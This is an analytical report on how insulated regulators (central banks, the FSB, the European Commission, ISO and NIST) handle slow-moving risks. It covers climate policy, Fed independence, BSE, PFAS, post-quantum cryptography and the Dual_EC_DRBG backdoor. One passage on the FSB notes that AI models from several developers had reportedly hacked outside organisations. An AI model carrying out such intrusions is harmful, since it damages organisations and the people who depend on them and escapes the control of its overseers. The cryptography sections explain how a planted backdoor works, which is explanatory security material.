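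Among the big central banks, the ECB went furthest on climate. The EU treaties require it to support the Union's general economic policies as long as price stability doesn't suffer, which gives it some room to act. In October 2022 it began tilting its corporate bond purchases towards firms with better climate scores. Isabel Schnabel, a member of its Executive Board, had argued that buying in proportion to the market favoured polluters, because carbon-heavy firms issue a lot of bonds. But the ECB was buying bonds to manage inflation, and when it stopped, by the end of 2024, the tilt ended too.

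The ECB's climate measures as a lender and supervisor have lasted better. In July 2025 it announced that, from the second half of 2026, it would lend less against corporate bonds that stood to lose value in a shift to a greener economy. That November it imposed its first penalty on a bank over climate risk, charging Spain's ABANCA €187,650 for missing a deadline to assess its exposure. The sum is tiny for a bank, but the penalty shows that the ECB was willing to enforce its demands.

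Critics reply that voters, not central bankers, should decide which industries get cheaper credit, and that central banks will lose their independence if they stray into politics. Fed chair Jerome Powell took this position in January 2023, saying that without explicit legislation, the Fed should not use its tools to promote a greener economy.

The Fed's behaviour on climate followed the electoral calendar fairly closely. It joined the Network for Greening the Financial System, a climate network of central banks and supervisors, in December 2020, six weeks after Joe Biden won the presidency. It left on 17 January 2025, three days before Donald Trump returned to office, and explained that the network's work had grown beyond the Fed's legal mandate. That argument is serious, but the Fed could equally have made it in 2020. In October 2025 the Fed and two other US regulators withdrew their guidance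 to large banks on climate risk.

International standards weakened at about the same time. In November 2023 the Basel Committee proposed that banks disclose their climate risks from 2026. In June 2025 it published the framework but left each country to decide whether to use it. A month later the FSB (2025) told the G20 that its climate work would focus on coordination, information sharing and analysis. Both bodies work by consensus, so they can hardly move far ahead of their most reluctant large member.

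### The Financial Stability Board takes up advanced AI

The FSB published its first report on AI in finance in 2017, when the main worries included many firms relying on the same few suppliers. The subject became much more urgent in April 2026 because of Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic that raised fears of autonomous cyberattacks. The FSB began collecting information about the model from its members, Claims Journal reported. Officials worried that financial systems outside the United States were at a disadvantage because they had little access to the model. Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada and head of the FSB's main committee for monitoring risks, said the board would share the information it had.

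On 31 August 2026 the FSB published a letter from its chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. Bailey warned that the most capable AI models could change the speed, scale and economics of cyberattacks and so undermine confidence in the whole financial system. He wrote that the risks "will not respect national borders" (Roland, 2026, *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*). The letter also said that many jurisdictions lack effective procedures for managing how developers build, release and deploy such models, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability*. Bailey asked governments to support safe and responsible release as a priority.

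Some of the letter was closer to the FSB's usual work. Bailey worried about high prices for AI-related investments and about investors buying with borrowed money, much the same mixture of rising prices and rising debt that Borio and Lowe had described in 2002. Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026) also notes his concern that AI companies and cloud providers increasingly invest in each other. A fall in one could then spread to others.

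The FSB could do little about model release beyond making the request. Its members can give orders to banks, but as financial authorities they have no general power over the companies that build AI. The FSB itself can't test a model, demand access to one or delay its release. According to the press release accompanying the letter, the FSB (2026) was looking at what it could do "within its mandate and expertise".

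In October, the FSB sent the G20 its final sound practices for the responsible adoption of AI (listed in Basar (2026), *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins*). Bailey had warned about how developers release models, but the FSB's advice was about how financial firms should use them. The ECB could go further because it supervises banks directly. PYMNTS reported that it told euro-area banks to submit plans by 31 October for dealing with the threats from new models. Those plans may make the banks harder to attack, but they don't change the models themselves.

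The FSB deserves credit for speed, since less than five months passed between the Mythos discussions and Bailey's letter. But by August, models from several developers had reportedly already hacked outside organisations, so Bailey was warning about a danger that had begun to appear rather than foreseeing it.

### How secure is independence?

All of this assumes that politicians leave central bankers in their jobs. The Fed is a national body, but the attack on it since 2025 is the most serious recent test of insulation anywhere. Its seven governors serve staggered fourteen-year terms, and the president can remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 Trump, who wanted lower interest rates, tried to fire one of them, Lisa Cook. He accused her of having committed mortgage fraud in 2021, before she joined the Fed. She denies it. No president had tried to fire a governor before in the Fed's 111-year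 history.

The Supreme Court decided two cases about such removals on 29 June 2026. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) it held by six votes to three that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition and consumer protection, for any reason. This overruled a 1935 precedent that had supported independent agencies. The majority reasoned that officials who carry out the law have to answer to the president, because otherwise voters have nobody to hold responsible for what they do, which is also a good summary of the democratic case against insulation.

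In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court voted five to four to let Cook stay in office while her lawsuit continues. It ruled that "cause" for removal must meet a substantial threshold, that the president must give a governor notice and a chance to reply, and that the Fed's for-cause protection is constitutional. It reasoned that a governor who knew she could lose her job over any misstep would have that in mind when she voted. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting, saw "serious tension" with the other ruling, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).

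The Court did not decide whether the accusation against Cook amounts to cause, so Trump could try again to remove her. In October the White House set up a committee of his top economic adviser and two other people he had chosen for government posts to investigate her. Cook has refused to appear before it (ABC News, *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing*, 2026), and her lawyer calls it a façade for a decision already made. The hearing is due on 14 December.

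| Official | Who can remove them, and why | How to change the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commissioner | The president, for any reason | Constitutional amendment, or a new Supreme Court ruling |
| Fed governor | The president, for cause, after notice and a chance to reply | Ordinary act of Congress |
| ECB Executive Board member | The Court of Justice, at the bank's request, for serious misconduct or unfitness | Treaty revision |

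The ECB's protection is the strongest of the three, and it also covers the national central bank governors who make up most of its Governing Council. Strong protection against removal on a pretext will sometimes also protect someone who ought to go. In 2018 Latvia's anti-corruption office suspended the governor of its central bank, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, on suspicion of bribery. The Court of Justice annulled the suspension a year later because Latvia had not produced enough evidence, and he served out his term. In 2023 a Latvian court convicted him of taking bribes.

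The ECB's treaty protection has limits. Governments still choose its leaders, and in 2020 Germany's constitutional court challenged one of its bond-buying programmes. Even so, no European leader could remove an ECB board member the way Trump is trying to remove Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook.

The American rulings are a bigger obstacle for a technology regulator than the Fed's survival might suggest. The Supreme Court treated the Fed as an exception because it saw the Fed as a successor to the national banks that Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816. A federal agency that wrote and enforced rules for AI developers would have no similar precedent, so the president could probably fire its leaders at will.

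## How has the European Commission dealt with slow risks from food, crops and chemicals?

The European Commission can seldom ban a chemical or approve a crop on its own authority, because national governments vote on most of its decisions about individual products. It is therefore less insulated than the European Central Bank, which can change interest rates by itself. A parliamentary inquiry, a court and the EU's auditors have all examined how the Commission has handled slow-moving risks.

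### How the Commission regulates a technology

Parliament and the Council amend and adopt the laws the Commission proposes, but they usually leave decisions about particular products to the Commission. The Commission first asks an expert agency for a scientific opinion. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses food, crops and pesticides, and the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) assesses most other chemicals. These agencies mainly advise, partly because EU case law, starting with Meroni, limits the powers that can be delegated to them. The Commission then drafts a decision, in which it may also weigh costs and politics.

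The draft goes through comitology, the procedure in which committees of member-state officials vote on the Commission's implementing decisions. (The AI Act relies on it too.) A draft passes with a qualified majority, which means at least 15 of the 27 states with at least 65% of the EU's population. Stopping it outright takes a qualified majority against. Since 2011 the usual rules for decisions on health and safety have worked like this:

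| Result of the vote | First committee | Appeal committee |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified majority in favour | Commission must adopt the draft | Commission must adopt the draft |
| Qualified majority against | Commission may amend the draft or appeal | Commission may not adopt the draft |
| Neither | Commission may amend the draft or appeal | Commission may adopt the draft or drop it |

The last row matters most. Governments often abstain, sometimes because the parties in a coalition disagree. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against when counting towards a majority in favour. Germany, France, Austria and Luxembourg together have about 36% of the EU's population, so if those four abstain, a draft can't get a qualified majority even if the other 23 governments vote for it.

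The Commission then has to decide alone. In 2013 it restricted three neonicotinoid insecticides to protect bees after the appeal committee failed to reach a majority, and in 2023, after another deadlock, it renewed the approval of the weedkiller glyphosate for ten years. Jean-Claude Juncker, then its president, complained in 2016 that governments were forcing the Commission to take decisions they would not take themselves. A few months later the Commission proposed ignoring abstentions in the appeal committee and publishing how each government voted. The proposal stalled, which is unsurprising if governments delegate partly to avoid blame.

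On paper, the Commission has a strong duty to act early. The Maastricht Treaty, signed in 1992, bases EU environmental policy on the precautionary principle, which allows authorities to act against a serious threat without waiting for full scientific proof. In 2000, the Commission issued guidance that such measures should be proportionate, take account of costs and benefits, and change as the evidence improves. Some EU laws also put the burden of proof on firms, which must show that a product is safe before selling it.

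### Mad cow disease

British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in November 1986. Cattle caught it from feed made out of other cattle, and Britain banned that feed in July 1988. Because the disease takes about five years to develop, the number of sick animals kept rising until 1992. A British scientific panel concluded in 1989 that people were unlikely to catch it, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if this conclusion was wrong.

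France, Germany and Italy stopped importing British beef in 1990 because of BSE (mad cow disease). The Commission treated these bans as a breach of the single market and helped to get them lifted in return for extra checks. Britain had banned the cattle feed suspected of spreading the disease in 1988, but the Commission did not ban it across the EU until 1994. On 20 March 1996 the British government announced that ten unusually young patients had probably caught a human form of BSE, and a week later the Commission banned exports of British beef. The human form eventually killed 178 people in Britain.

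The European Parliament set up an inquiry committee that July, the first of its inquiry committees to finish its work (Mann, 1997, *Euro MPs pull no punches in BSE inquiry*). Most of the blame went to Britain. According to the newspaper European Voice, a leaked draft listed twelve areas of alleged British negligence, but it also accused the Commission of apparently putting the beef market ahead of public safety. When Parliament debated the final report in February 1997, Manuel Medina Ortega, the Spanish member who had drafted it, criticized the Commission for not using the powers it had (Parltrack, *Allegations of infringements or maladministration in the application of Community law*).

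The inquiry was especially critical of the years from 1990 to 1994, when cases in Britain were rising quickly. The Irish Times' *MacSharry to appear at BSE inquiry* reported that some members thought the Commission had deliberately played down the danger to consumers. Five of the nine members of the Scientific Veterinary Committee that advised the Commission were British, and its chair was usually British too (Just Food's *UK caused BSE fiasco says EU parliament*). An official told reporters at the time that the committee's membership had changed after someone submitted a controversial note.

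Lord Plumb, who led the British Conservatives in the Parliament, defended the Commission, saying that the draft relied on hindsight and that the Commission had covered nothing up (The Irish Times' *All the BSE actions were backed by Commission*). His objection about hindsight was reasonable, since few scientists in 1990 expected the disease to infect people. But the British panel had explained what was at stake, and the precautionary principle is meant for warnings about such low-probability risks.

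The Commission was too poorly insulated here from the country and the industry with the most to lose. The treaty banned it from taking instructions, but that does little to stop influence that comes through expert advice. The department handling the disease was also responsible for the beef market, so no one there had the job of putting health first. The Commission's scientific committees also worked in secret, which insulated it too much from Parliament and the public.

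Pressure from elected politicians led the Commission to fix some of this. Parliament gave it until the end of 1997 to reform itself or face censure, and the Commission responded by opening up the scientific committees and announcing a hundred more food inspectors (The Irish Times' *Procedures are reformed after BSE criticism*). It also moved the committees from the agriculture department to the consumer department. In 2002 the EU created EFSA to separate scientific advice from market management.

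National governments did no better. In April 1999 two members of the European Parliament described the failure of 13 of the 15 member states to implement the EU's BSE rules as "catastrophic" (CORDIS's *BSE crisis is not over*). The Commission had decided in 1997 that all slaughterhouses must remove the riskiest tissue, such as brains and spinal cords, from the start of 1998. The Council repeatedly postponed the rule, which took effect in October 2000. Germany, which had believed itself free of the disease, found its first home-bred case the following month. By then the Commission was trying to act early and governments were delaying it, so more insulation would have helped.

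### Genetically modified crops

In January 1997, while the BSE inquiry was still running, the Commission approved a maize genetically modified to resist insects. Most governments opposed it, but under the rules of the time a simple majority could not stop the approval. Austria and Luxembourg banned the maize within weeks. In June 1999 five governments declared that they would block further approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing modified products. The EU approved no new modified crop between October 1998 and May 2004.

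The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged this moratorium at the World Trade Organization, where a panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused undue delay in handling applications. By then, new EU laws required an EFSA assessment of every crop and made labels compulsory, and the Commission hoped that governments would start to agree.

In a 2015 review, the Commission reported that it had taken every authorisation decision under the 2003 law on genetically modified food and feed without majority support from the committee of member states. It still approved dozens of crops for import, mostly as animal feed, but was much more hesitant to let farmers grow them. The only modified crop that European farmers still grow commercially, an insect-resistant maize, was authorised in 1998.

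The developer of a rival maize, known as 1507, applied for permission in 2001, and EFSA gave a favourable opinion in 2005. In 2013 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to move the application forward. At a vote in February 2014, 19 of the 28 governments opposed approval, but they fell short of a qualified majority against. The Commission then had the legal power, and arguably the duty, to approve the crop, but it held back.

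In 2015 the EU returned part of the decision to national governments by letting them ban the cultivation of an EU-approved genetically modified crop for reasons such as land use or farm policy, without disputing EFSA's assessment. Seventeen had done so for their whole territory by the end of the year. This was an honest way to handle the disagreement, because much of it was about seed patents, large-scale farming and the firms involved rather than toxicology, and EFSA had no mandate to settle those issues.

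The EU has since relaxed its rules for newer methods, such as gene editing, that change a plant's own DNA. In 2018 the Court of Justice held that gene-edited plants fell under the older law on genetically modified organisms. The Commission proposed a separate law in July 2023, and Parliament gave final approval on 17 June 2026 to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* (2026). Plants whose genetic changes could also occur naturally or through conventional breeding go into category 1, which the EU will treat much like conventional crops, according to Lithuania's Ministry of Environment's *European Parliament adopts new rules on genomic techniques* (2026). National governments may still ban growing category 2 plants, which have more complex changes, and organic farmers may not use plants from either category (ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic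 Techniques in Agriculture*). The rules apply two years after the law enters into force.

The NGT regulation came late for the seed industry. Euroseeds' *EU finally adopts NGT Regulation* (2026) described the legislative process as "exceptionally long and complex". The German chemicals company BASF had moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to the United States in 2012 because so few European consumers, farmers and politicians accepted the technology. The evidence on health supports the industry. A large review by the US National Academies in 2016 found no sign that eating modified crops was riskier than eating conventional ones, though it described weeds resistant to the herbicides used on some of those crops as a major agricultural problem.

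More insulation would almost certainly have produced faster approvals, but it would also have meant overriding 19 governments on what their own farmers could plant. The dispute was about the goal itself, and the case for insulation is weakest in disputes of that kind.

### Endocrine disruptors

Endocrine disruptors are chemicals that interfere with hormones. Wildlife biologists had linked some of them to reproductive problems by the early 1990s, and the EU adopted a strategy on them in 1999. To restrict them in products, regulators first need criteria for identifying them. In a 2012 law on biocides (products such as disinfectants and insect sprays), Parliament and the Council told the Commission to adopt scientific criteria by 13 December 2013.

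The Commission's environment department had a draft ready in June 2013. Pesticide and chemical firms objected that it would take useful products off the market, and a group of toxicologists attacked its scientific basis. The Commission's leadership then ordered an economic impact assessment, and the Commission missed the deadline.

Sweden sued the Commission, with support from Denmark, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Parliament and the Council. The Commission argued that it needed the impact assessment before choosing between possible criteria. On 16 December 2015 the General Court ruled that the Commission had broken EU law. The judges held that the deadline was clear and that nothing in the law required an impact assessment or allowed one to postpone the criteria.

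Even then, the Commission took until September 2017 to adopt the criteria, which applied from June 2018, four and a half years late. Until then, regulators had to use cruder interim criteria. The judgment carried no fine. Parliament had more success with the parallel criteria for pesticides. It vetoed the first version in October 2017 because that version exempted chemicals designed to disrupt pests' hormones.

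Governments can't be blamed for this delay, because the biocides law let the Commission adopt the criteria without a vote in a comitology committee, subject only to a veto by Parliament or the Council. This was as close as the Commission usually gets to a central bank's freedom, and it still chose to wait. Insulation from elected legislators also did not stop the affected industries from easily reaching the Commission's leadership with their arguments. To the extent that their lobbying caused the delay, this was capture, which a longer term of office or a stronger ban on instructions would not have prevented.

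### REACH and the "forever chemicals"

Until 2007, European authorities had to show that a chemical was dangerous before they could restrict it, and firms could keep selling about 100,000 substances already on the market in 1981 with little testing. In the 1990s the EU picked about 140 of these for priority assessment, but assessed even those slowly. REACH, the chemicals law that took effect in June 2007, was supposed to end this. It requires any firm that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year to register it with safety data, a principle the EU calls "no data, no market".

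PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances) are the hardest test of REACH so far. Their carbon-fluorine bonds are so strong that the chemicals hardly break down, and firms use them in non-stick pans, waterproof clothing, firefighting foam and computer chips. The American manufacturer 3M found them in its workers' blood in the 1970s. In 2000 it announced that it would stop making PFOS, one of the best known, and the EU restricted that substance in 2006.

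The EU acted early by world standards on PFAS ("forever chemicals"). About 10,000 PFAS exist, and firms make or use roughly 1,400 of them, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026). Restricting one takes five years on average, and firms often then switch to another, unrestricted PFAS. The auditors concluded that the principle of "no data, no market" has remained largely theoretical for PFAS, because the law has not produced enough information to judge the dangers of most of them.

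Two gaps in REACH help to explain this. Polymers, including the non-stick coating on pans, are exempt from registration. The law puts the burden of proof on firms only when they register a substance. To restrict a substance, authorities still have to show an unacceptable risk, so firms benefit from the missing data on thousands of poorly studied chemicals.

In January 2023 Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and Norway (which applies REACH without being in the EU) tried to avoid this one-by-one approach by proposing a restriction on all PFAS at once. Under REACH, ECHA's risk committee has nine months to assess a proposed restriction and its committee for costs and benefits has a year, but they took more than three years to assess this one.

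The risk committee adopted its opinion on 2 March 2026. The socio-economic committee followed on 19 November, almost five and a half years after the five countries formally announced their plan (Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*). Both want a broad restriction, but the risk committee favours a full ban on scientific grounds, while the socio-economic committee prefers a ban with exemptions for particular uses, as Linklaters' *EU universal PFAS restriction process enters its decisive phase* explained after the draft opinion. At the draft stage, the socio-economic committee had not assessed some sectors fully enough to judge whether a ban there would be proportionate (Arnold & Porter's *ECHA Committees Advance Broad PFAS Restriction Under REACH* (2026)).

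The decision now passes to the Commission, which will draft the restriction and put it to a vote in the REACH Committee of member states. Parliament and the Council can then object. Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) reported that the legislation was due in early 2027. Given the remaining steps, that is more likely to mean a draft than a law in force.

A Commission spokesperson defended the timetable, saying that a ban on more than 10,000 substances needed "a measured pace for a thorough assessment" to be legally robust, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Race to defuse EU forever chemicals 'bomb'* (2026). Industry would challenge a careless ban in court. A study for the European Parliament also found that replacing PFAS in aerospace, defence, green energy and semiconductors was often technically impossible. It recommended exemptions without time limits for critical sectors, the regulatory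 news service CDX reported.

Delay also has costs, with PFAS-related healthcare in Europe estimated at €52 billion to €84 billion a year (Huppe (2026), in *EU failing to protect consumers from ‘forever chemicals’*). The EU has legal limits for four PFAS in some foods, but a person could exceed the tolerable weekly intake by eating three eggs, or 39 grams of wild salmon, that contained the maximum amount allowed. The auditors did not examine the economic effects of restrictions, so their report does not show whether a faster ban would be worth its cost.

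The broad proposal did not speed up the narrower work either. According to the auditors, no one has started another PFAS restriction at EU level since the five countries submitted it. The EU did act on one group of PFAS by a separate route in 2026, when it added the long-chain PFCAs to its list of persistent pollutants (Générations Futures' *PFAS : les PFCA à chaîne longue (C9 à C21)* (2026)).

Most of the time went on assessment by independent committees, before any vote by governments, and the delay didn't require anyone to pressure the scientists. The proposal drew more than 5,600 comments, many from firms describing uses they wanted to keep. An independent body that has limited staff, must answer every objection and faces no penalty for missing its deadline can be very slow even when everyone does their job properly. More insulation wouldn't have shortened the delay, but more money and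 a rule that shifted the burden of proof to firms might have.

Some member states set stricter rules on PFAS without waiting for the EU. France, for example, banned PFAS in clothing, cosmetics and ski wax from January 2026. By contrast, a third of member states carried out no targeted checks between 2020 and 2025 on whether firms were obeying existing PFAS restrictions.

### Early warnings and late action

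*Late lessons from early warnings*, a report by the European Environment Agency, which collects data but cannot regulate, looked for a wider pattern. The first volume (2001) covered fourteen hazards, including asbestos, BSE and overfishing, and traced when someone first gave a credible warning and when authorities acted. A British factory inspector reported the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, but the EU's full ban did not take effect until 2005. The second volume (2013) added cases such as leaded petrol and insecticides that harm bees.

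Regulators in these cases were usually warned decades before they acted. They waited for more certainty, or asked for research that did not address the warning, while industries grew up around the product and made a ban more expensive. The 2001 volume recommended keeping regulators independent of economic and political interests, which supports the case for insulation. It also warned against "paralysis by analysis", and the example of the PFAS committees suggests that independence does not prevent it.

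Anyone who collects disasters will find neglected warnings, so a fair test would also count the warnings that turned out to be wrong. A chapter in the second volume was an attempt at this, covering 88 cases that critics had described as false alarms. Only four were classified as cases where regulators had acted against a risk that wasn't real. In most of the others, the danger was real or scientists were still arguing about it.

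That count leaves out products that never reach the market, which are the industry's main complaint. In October 2013 the heads of several large companies, including chemical manufacturers, asked EU leaders to adopt an "innovation principle", under which officials would consider the effect on innovation whenever they took a precautionary decision. Modified crops are the companies' best example. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects more generally that strict precaution rules out every option, since banning a pesticide or a crop also carries risks. The Commission's 2000 guidance is meant to address this objection by requiring officials to examine the costs of acting and of not acting, and meeting that requirement has taken up much of the time spent on PFAS.

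Whether national governments would have done better alone depends on the government. Farmers added small doses of antibiotics to animal feed to make livestock grow faster, and a British committee warned in 1969 that this could breed resistant bacteria. Sweden, for example, banned the practice in 1986. When it joined the EU in 1995, it had to negotiate a temporary exemption to keep its ban, because EU law allowed the drugs. The EU then banned one of the antibiotics in 1997, four more from 1999 and the rest from January 2006. Swedish consumers gained little from the EU's role, but by 2006 the ban covered 25 countries, many of which had shown no sign of adopting one themselves.

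## How have standards bodies dealt with slow technical risks?

When the EU restricts a chemical, Commission officials write the rule and governments vote on it. For toys, lifts and many other products, EU law sets only broad safety requirements and leaves the technical detail to the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. ISO does similar work internationally, often jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Voters and ministers have little control over any of these bodies, so in practice it matters more who takes part in drafting the standards.

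### How a standard gets made

Under ISO's rules, a draft must go through several rounds before it becomes an international standard. "Participating members" are the national standards bodies that have signed up to work on a particular committee.

| Stage | Who decides | What it takes to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating members, in a three-month ballot | A simple majority, with at least five members supplying experts |
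| Working draft | Experts in a working group | Consensus among the experts |
| Committee draft | Participating members | Consensus on the technical content |
| Enquiry | All ISO members, in a three-month ballot | Two-thirds of participating members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | All ISO members, in a two-month ballot | Same as for the enquiry |

Suppose a committee has 30 participating members and a total of 60 countries vote on its draft. The draft passes if at least 20 of the committee's members vote for it and no more than 15 of the 60 countries vote against it. The earlier rounds work by consensus, which ISO defines as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important group, so the chair has to judge whose opposition counts.

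The rules also make it easier to approve a draft than to oppose it. According to *Opplæringstrinn II*, a set of training slides from Norway's standards body, Standard Norge, a country must give technical reasons for voting no but not for voting yes. Countries usually abstain when they have no interest in the subject or no experts on it. A draft can therefore pass even if few of the countries voting have studied it closely.

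The experts who draft ISO standards are supposed to act independently, not as delegates of their countries. But ISO doesn't pay them. Their employers usually cover their working hours and travel, and often a membership fee to the national body that nominates them. Writing a standard commonly takes about three years. The expense is easy to justify for a company whose product depends on the standard, but usually too high for a small charity.

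CEN and CENELEC work in a similar way, with members from 34 countries and votes weighted towards large countries. Their members must adopt the finished standard nationally and withdraw any conflicting national standard, whereas adopting an ISO standard is voluntary. The EU subsidises a few organisations that represent consumers, trade unions, small firms and environmental interests so that they can attend, but they have no vote on the final text. Since a 2022 reform, only the national bodies of EU and European Economic Area countries may take the main decisions on standards that the Commission has requested.

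A requested standard then goes back to the Commission. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, officials check whether the text accurately reflects the law and, if it does, publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption of compliance takes effect only after this publication.

### Replacing cryptography before quantum computers can break it

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could break the public-key cryptography that was starting to protect the internet. Nobody has built a machine large enough. But spies can store encrypted messages now and read them later if one is built, so anything that must stay secret for thirty years is already at risk. Replacing the algorithms also takes many years, because they are built into systems ranging from browsers to satellites.

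The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) did the most about this, though it is a national agency rather than a supranational one. It belongs to the Commerce Department, the president can dismiss its director at will, and it has hardly any of the ECB's protections. NIST ran an open international contest. According to slides by NIST's Lily Chen, the project began in 2012, four years before the formal call for proposals in December 2016. Researchers submitted 82 algorithms by the November 2017 deadline, and 69 met the entry requirements, as reported in The Quantum Insider's *NIST Releases Four PQC Algorithms For Standardization* (2023).

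Cryptographers then spent years publicly trying to break one another's entries in NIST's contest. In 2022 one of them broke Rainbow, a finalist, over a weekend on a laptop. Later that year, two others broke SIKE, which NIST had kept for further study, in about an hour on a single processor core. Both schemes had survived several years of scrutiny, so a quicker contest might have made one of them a standard.

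In August 2024 NIST published three standards: ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, which produce digital signatures. Most of ML-KEM's designers worked in Europe. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open group of engineers that writes the internet's protocols, has been adding the new algorithms to those protocols. Its draft *Hybrid KEM in the IKEv2* (2025) covers combining several algorithms in a protocol used to set up private networks, so that an attacker would have to break them all.

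ISO was slower than NIST. By October 2022 it was asking for comments on including three key-agreement algorithms, according to Classic McEliece (2026), the website of the team behind one of them. It published them in June 2026, almost two years after NIST's standards. However, its amendment, *Information technology — Security techniques — Encryption algorithms* (ISO/IEC, 2026), contains ML-KEM and two algorithms that NIST had not standardised, FrodoKEM and Classic McEliece.

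### What the AI discoveries of 2026 imply

The early start became more valuable on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Each company had been trying out AI models that it had not yet released, and each discovered, independently of the other, mathematical flaws in some of the codes that keep internet traffic secure. Both said that NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics, did not share these flaws and that the public was in no immediate danger. But as Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, they have not named the algorithms or explained how bad the damage is.

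NIST took seven years and eight months to get from its call for proposals to finished standards. At that pace, waiting for this discovery before issuing the call would have delayed the standards until August 2034. Because NIST started earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) could tell operators of sensitive government networks to speed up their move to algorithms that already existed.

Part of this was luck. NIST was preparing for quantum computers, and its replacements happened not to share the weaknesses that the AI models found. But in November Anthropic reported a new quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind two of the replacements, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which use lattices (grids of points) with a regular algebraic structure. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group concluded that the attack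 was far from practical, needing many more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even against the smallest versions. But the group expected the attack to improve, and it urged standards bodies to add algorithms based on other designs, even less efficient ones.

ISO had done some of that five months earlier. FrodoKEM uses lattices without the extra structure, and the review group thought Anthropic's results strengthened the case for those. Classic McEliece doesn't use lattices at all. The slower international process therefore added useful backups to the faster American one, although neither algorithm is as convenient to use as ML-KEM.

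A finished standard also protects nobody until people install it, and NIST's users were still putting that off even though NIST had dealt with the long-term risk a decade ahead. NIST's own transition plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), became final only in October 2026. Earlier that year, an executive order had moved the deadline for US federal agencies from 2035 to 2030, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). Even Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems several years from now, and brought the date forward to the first half of 2027 after their discovery.

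The contest also continues to expose weak designs. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that its Mythos model had significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was still evaluating. The work took the model about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was still choosing replacements.

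Post-quantum cryptography was an unusually favourable case for early action. Governments wanted to protect their own secrets, no big industry stood to lose from better algorithms, and anyone who thought a proposed algorithm was weak could try to prove it.

### A suspected backdoor

A decade before that contest, standards bodies had approved an algorithm that many cryptographers now believe the NSA designed to be breakable. The algorithm, Dual_EC_DRBG, generated the random numbers that computers need to make secret keys. It appeared in an ISO standard in 2005 and in NIST's guidance in 2006.

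The generator uses two fixed points, P and Q, on a mathematical curve. It keeps a secret number, s, and works like this:

1. It multiplies P by s and takes the x-coordinate of the result as its next secret number, s′.
2. It multiplies Q by s′, drops 16 of the 256 bits of that x-coordinate, and releases the remaining 240 as random output.
3. It repeats the process, starting from s′.

Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. That person can take one block of output and try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, which takes a computer very little time. One of them gives the point s′Q. Multiplying it by d gives d(s′Q) = s′(dQ) = s′P, and the x-coordinate of s′P is the generator's next secret number. A little more output confirms which guess was right, and from then on that person can predict every number the generator produces.

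Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained this at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They did not accuse anyone, and nobody has publicly shown that the NSA knows d. But the NSA had supplied P and Q, and outsiders could not check how it had chosen them. The generator was also slow and had known statistical flaws, so there was little reason to prefer it.

ISO's safeguards failed at the drafting stage. The US delegation had objected that ISO's own draft was underdeveloped and offered American work as a better starting point. In September 2013 The New York Times reported, from documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA had arranged with Canadian officials to submit a rewrite and eventually became the draft's sole editor. The countries that voted approved a text written by one intelligence service, and most had no one able to spot the problem.

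NIST advised people to stop using the generator that month, six years after the warning, and dropped it from its draft guidance in April 2014. By then the security company RSA had made the generator the default in a widely used product. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to do so, though RSA denied knowingly weakening its products. In 2015 the network company Juniper discovered that an intruder had tampered with its firewall software. Researchers found that the tampering replaced Q with a different point, which would have let the intruder read traffic that customers thought was private. The design was therefore dangerous even to people who trusted the NSA, because someone else could exploit the same weakness.

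ISO's distance from elected politicians did not protect it from an intelligence agency working through ISO's ordinary procedures. In 2014, an outside panel told NIST that it should be able to assess the NSA's advice independently and reject it where necessary. With this advice as background, NIST launched an open contest two years later in which outsiders could examine each design and the reasons behind it.

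### The AI committee that missed its deadline

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, marking exams and deciding who gets a loan. Providers must manage risks, use suitable data, allow for human oversight and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The Act doesn't define that level. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to supply the details in standards by 30 April 2025. (The separate rules for general-purpose models rely on a code of practice instead.)

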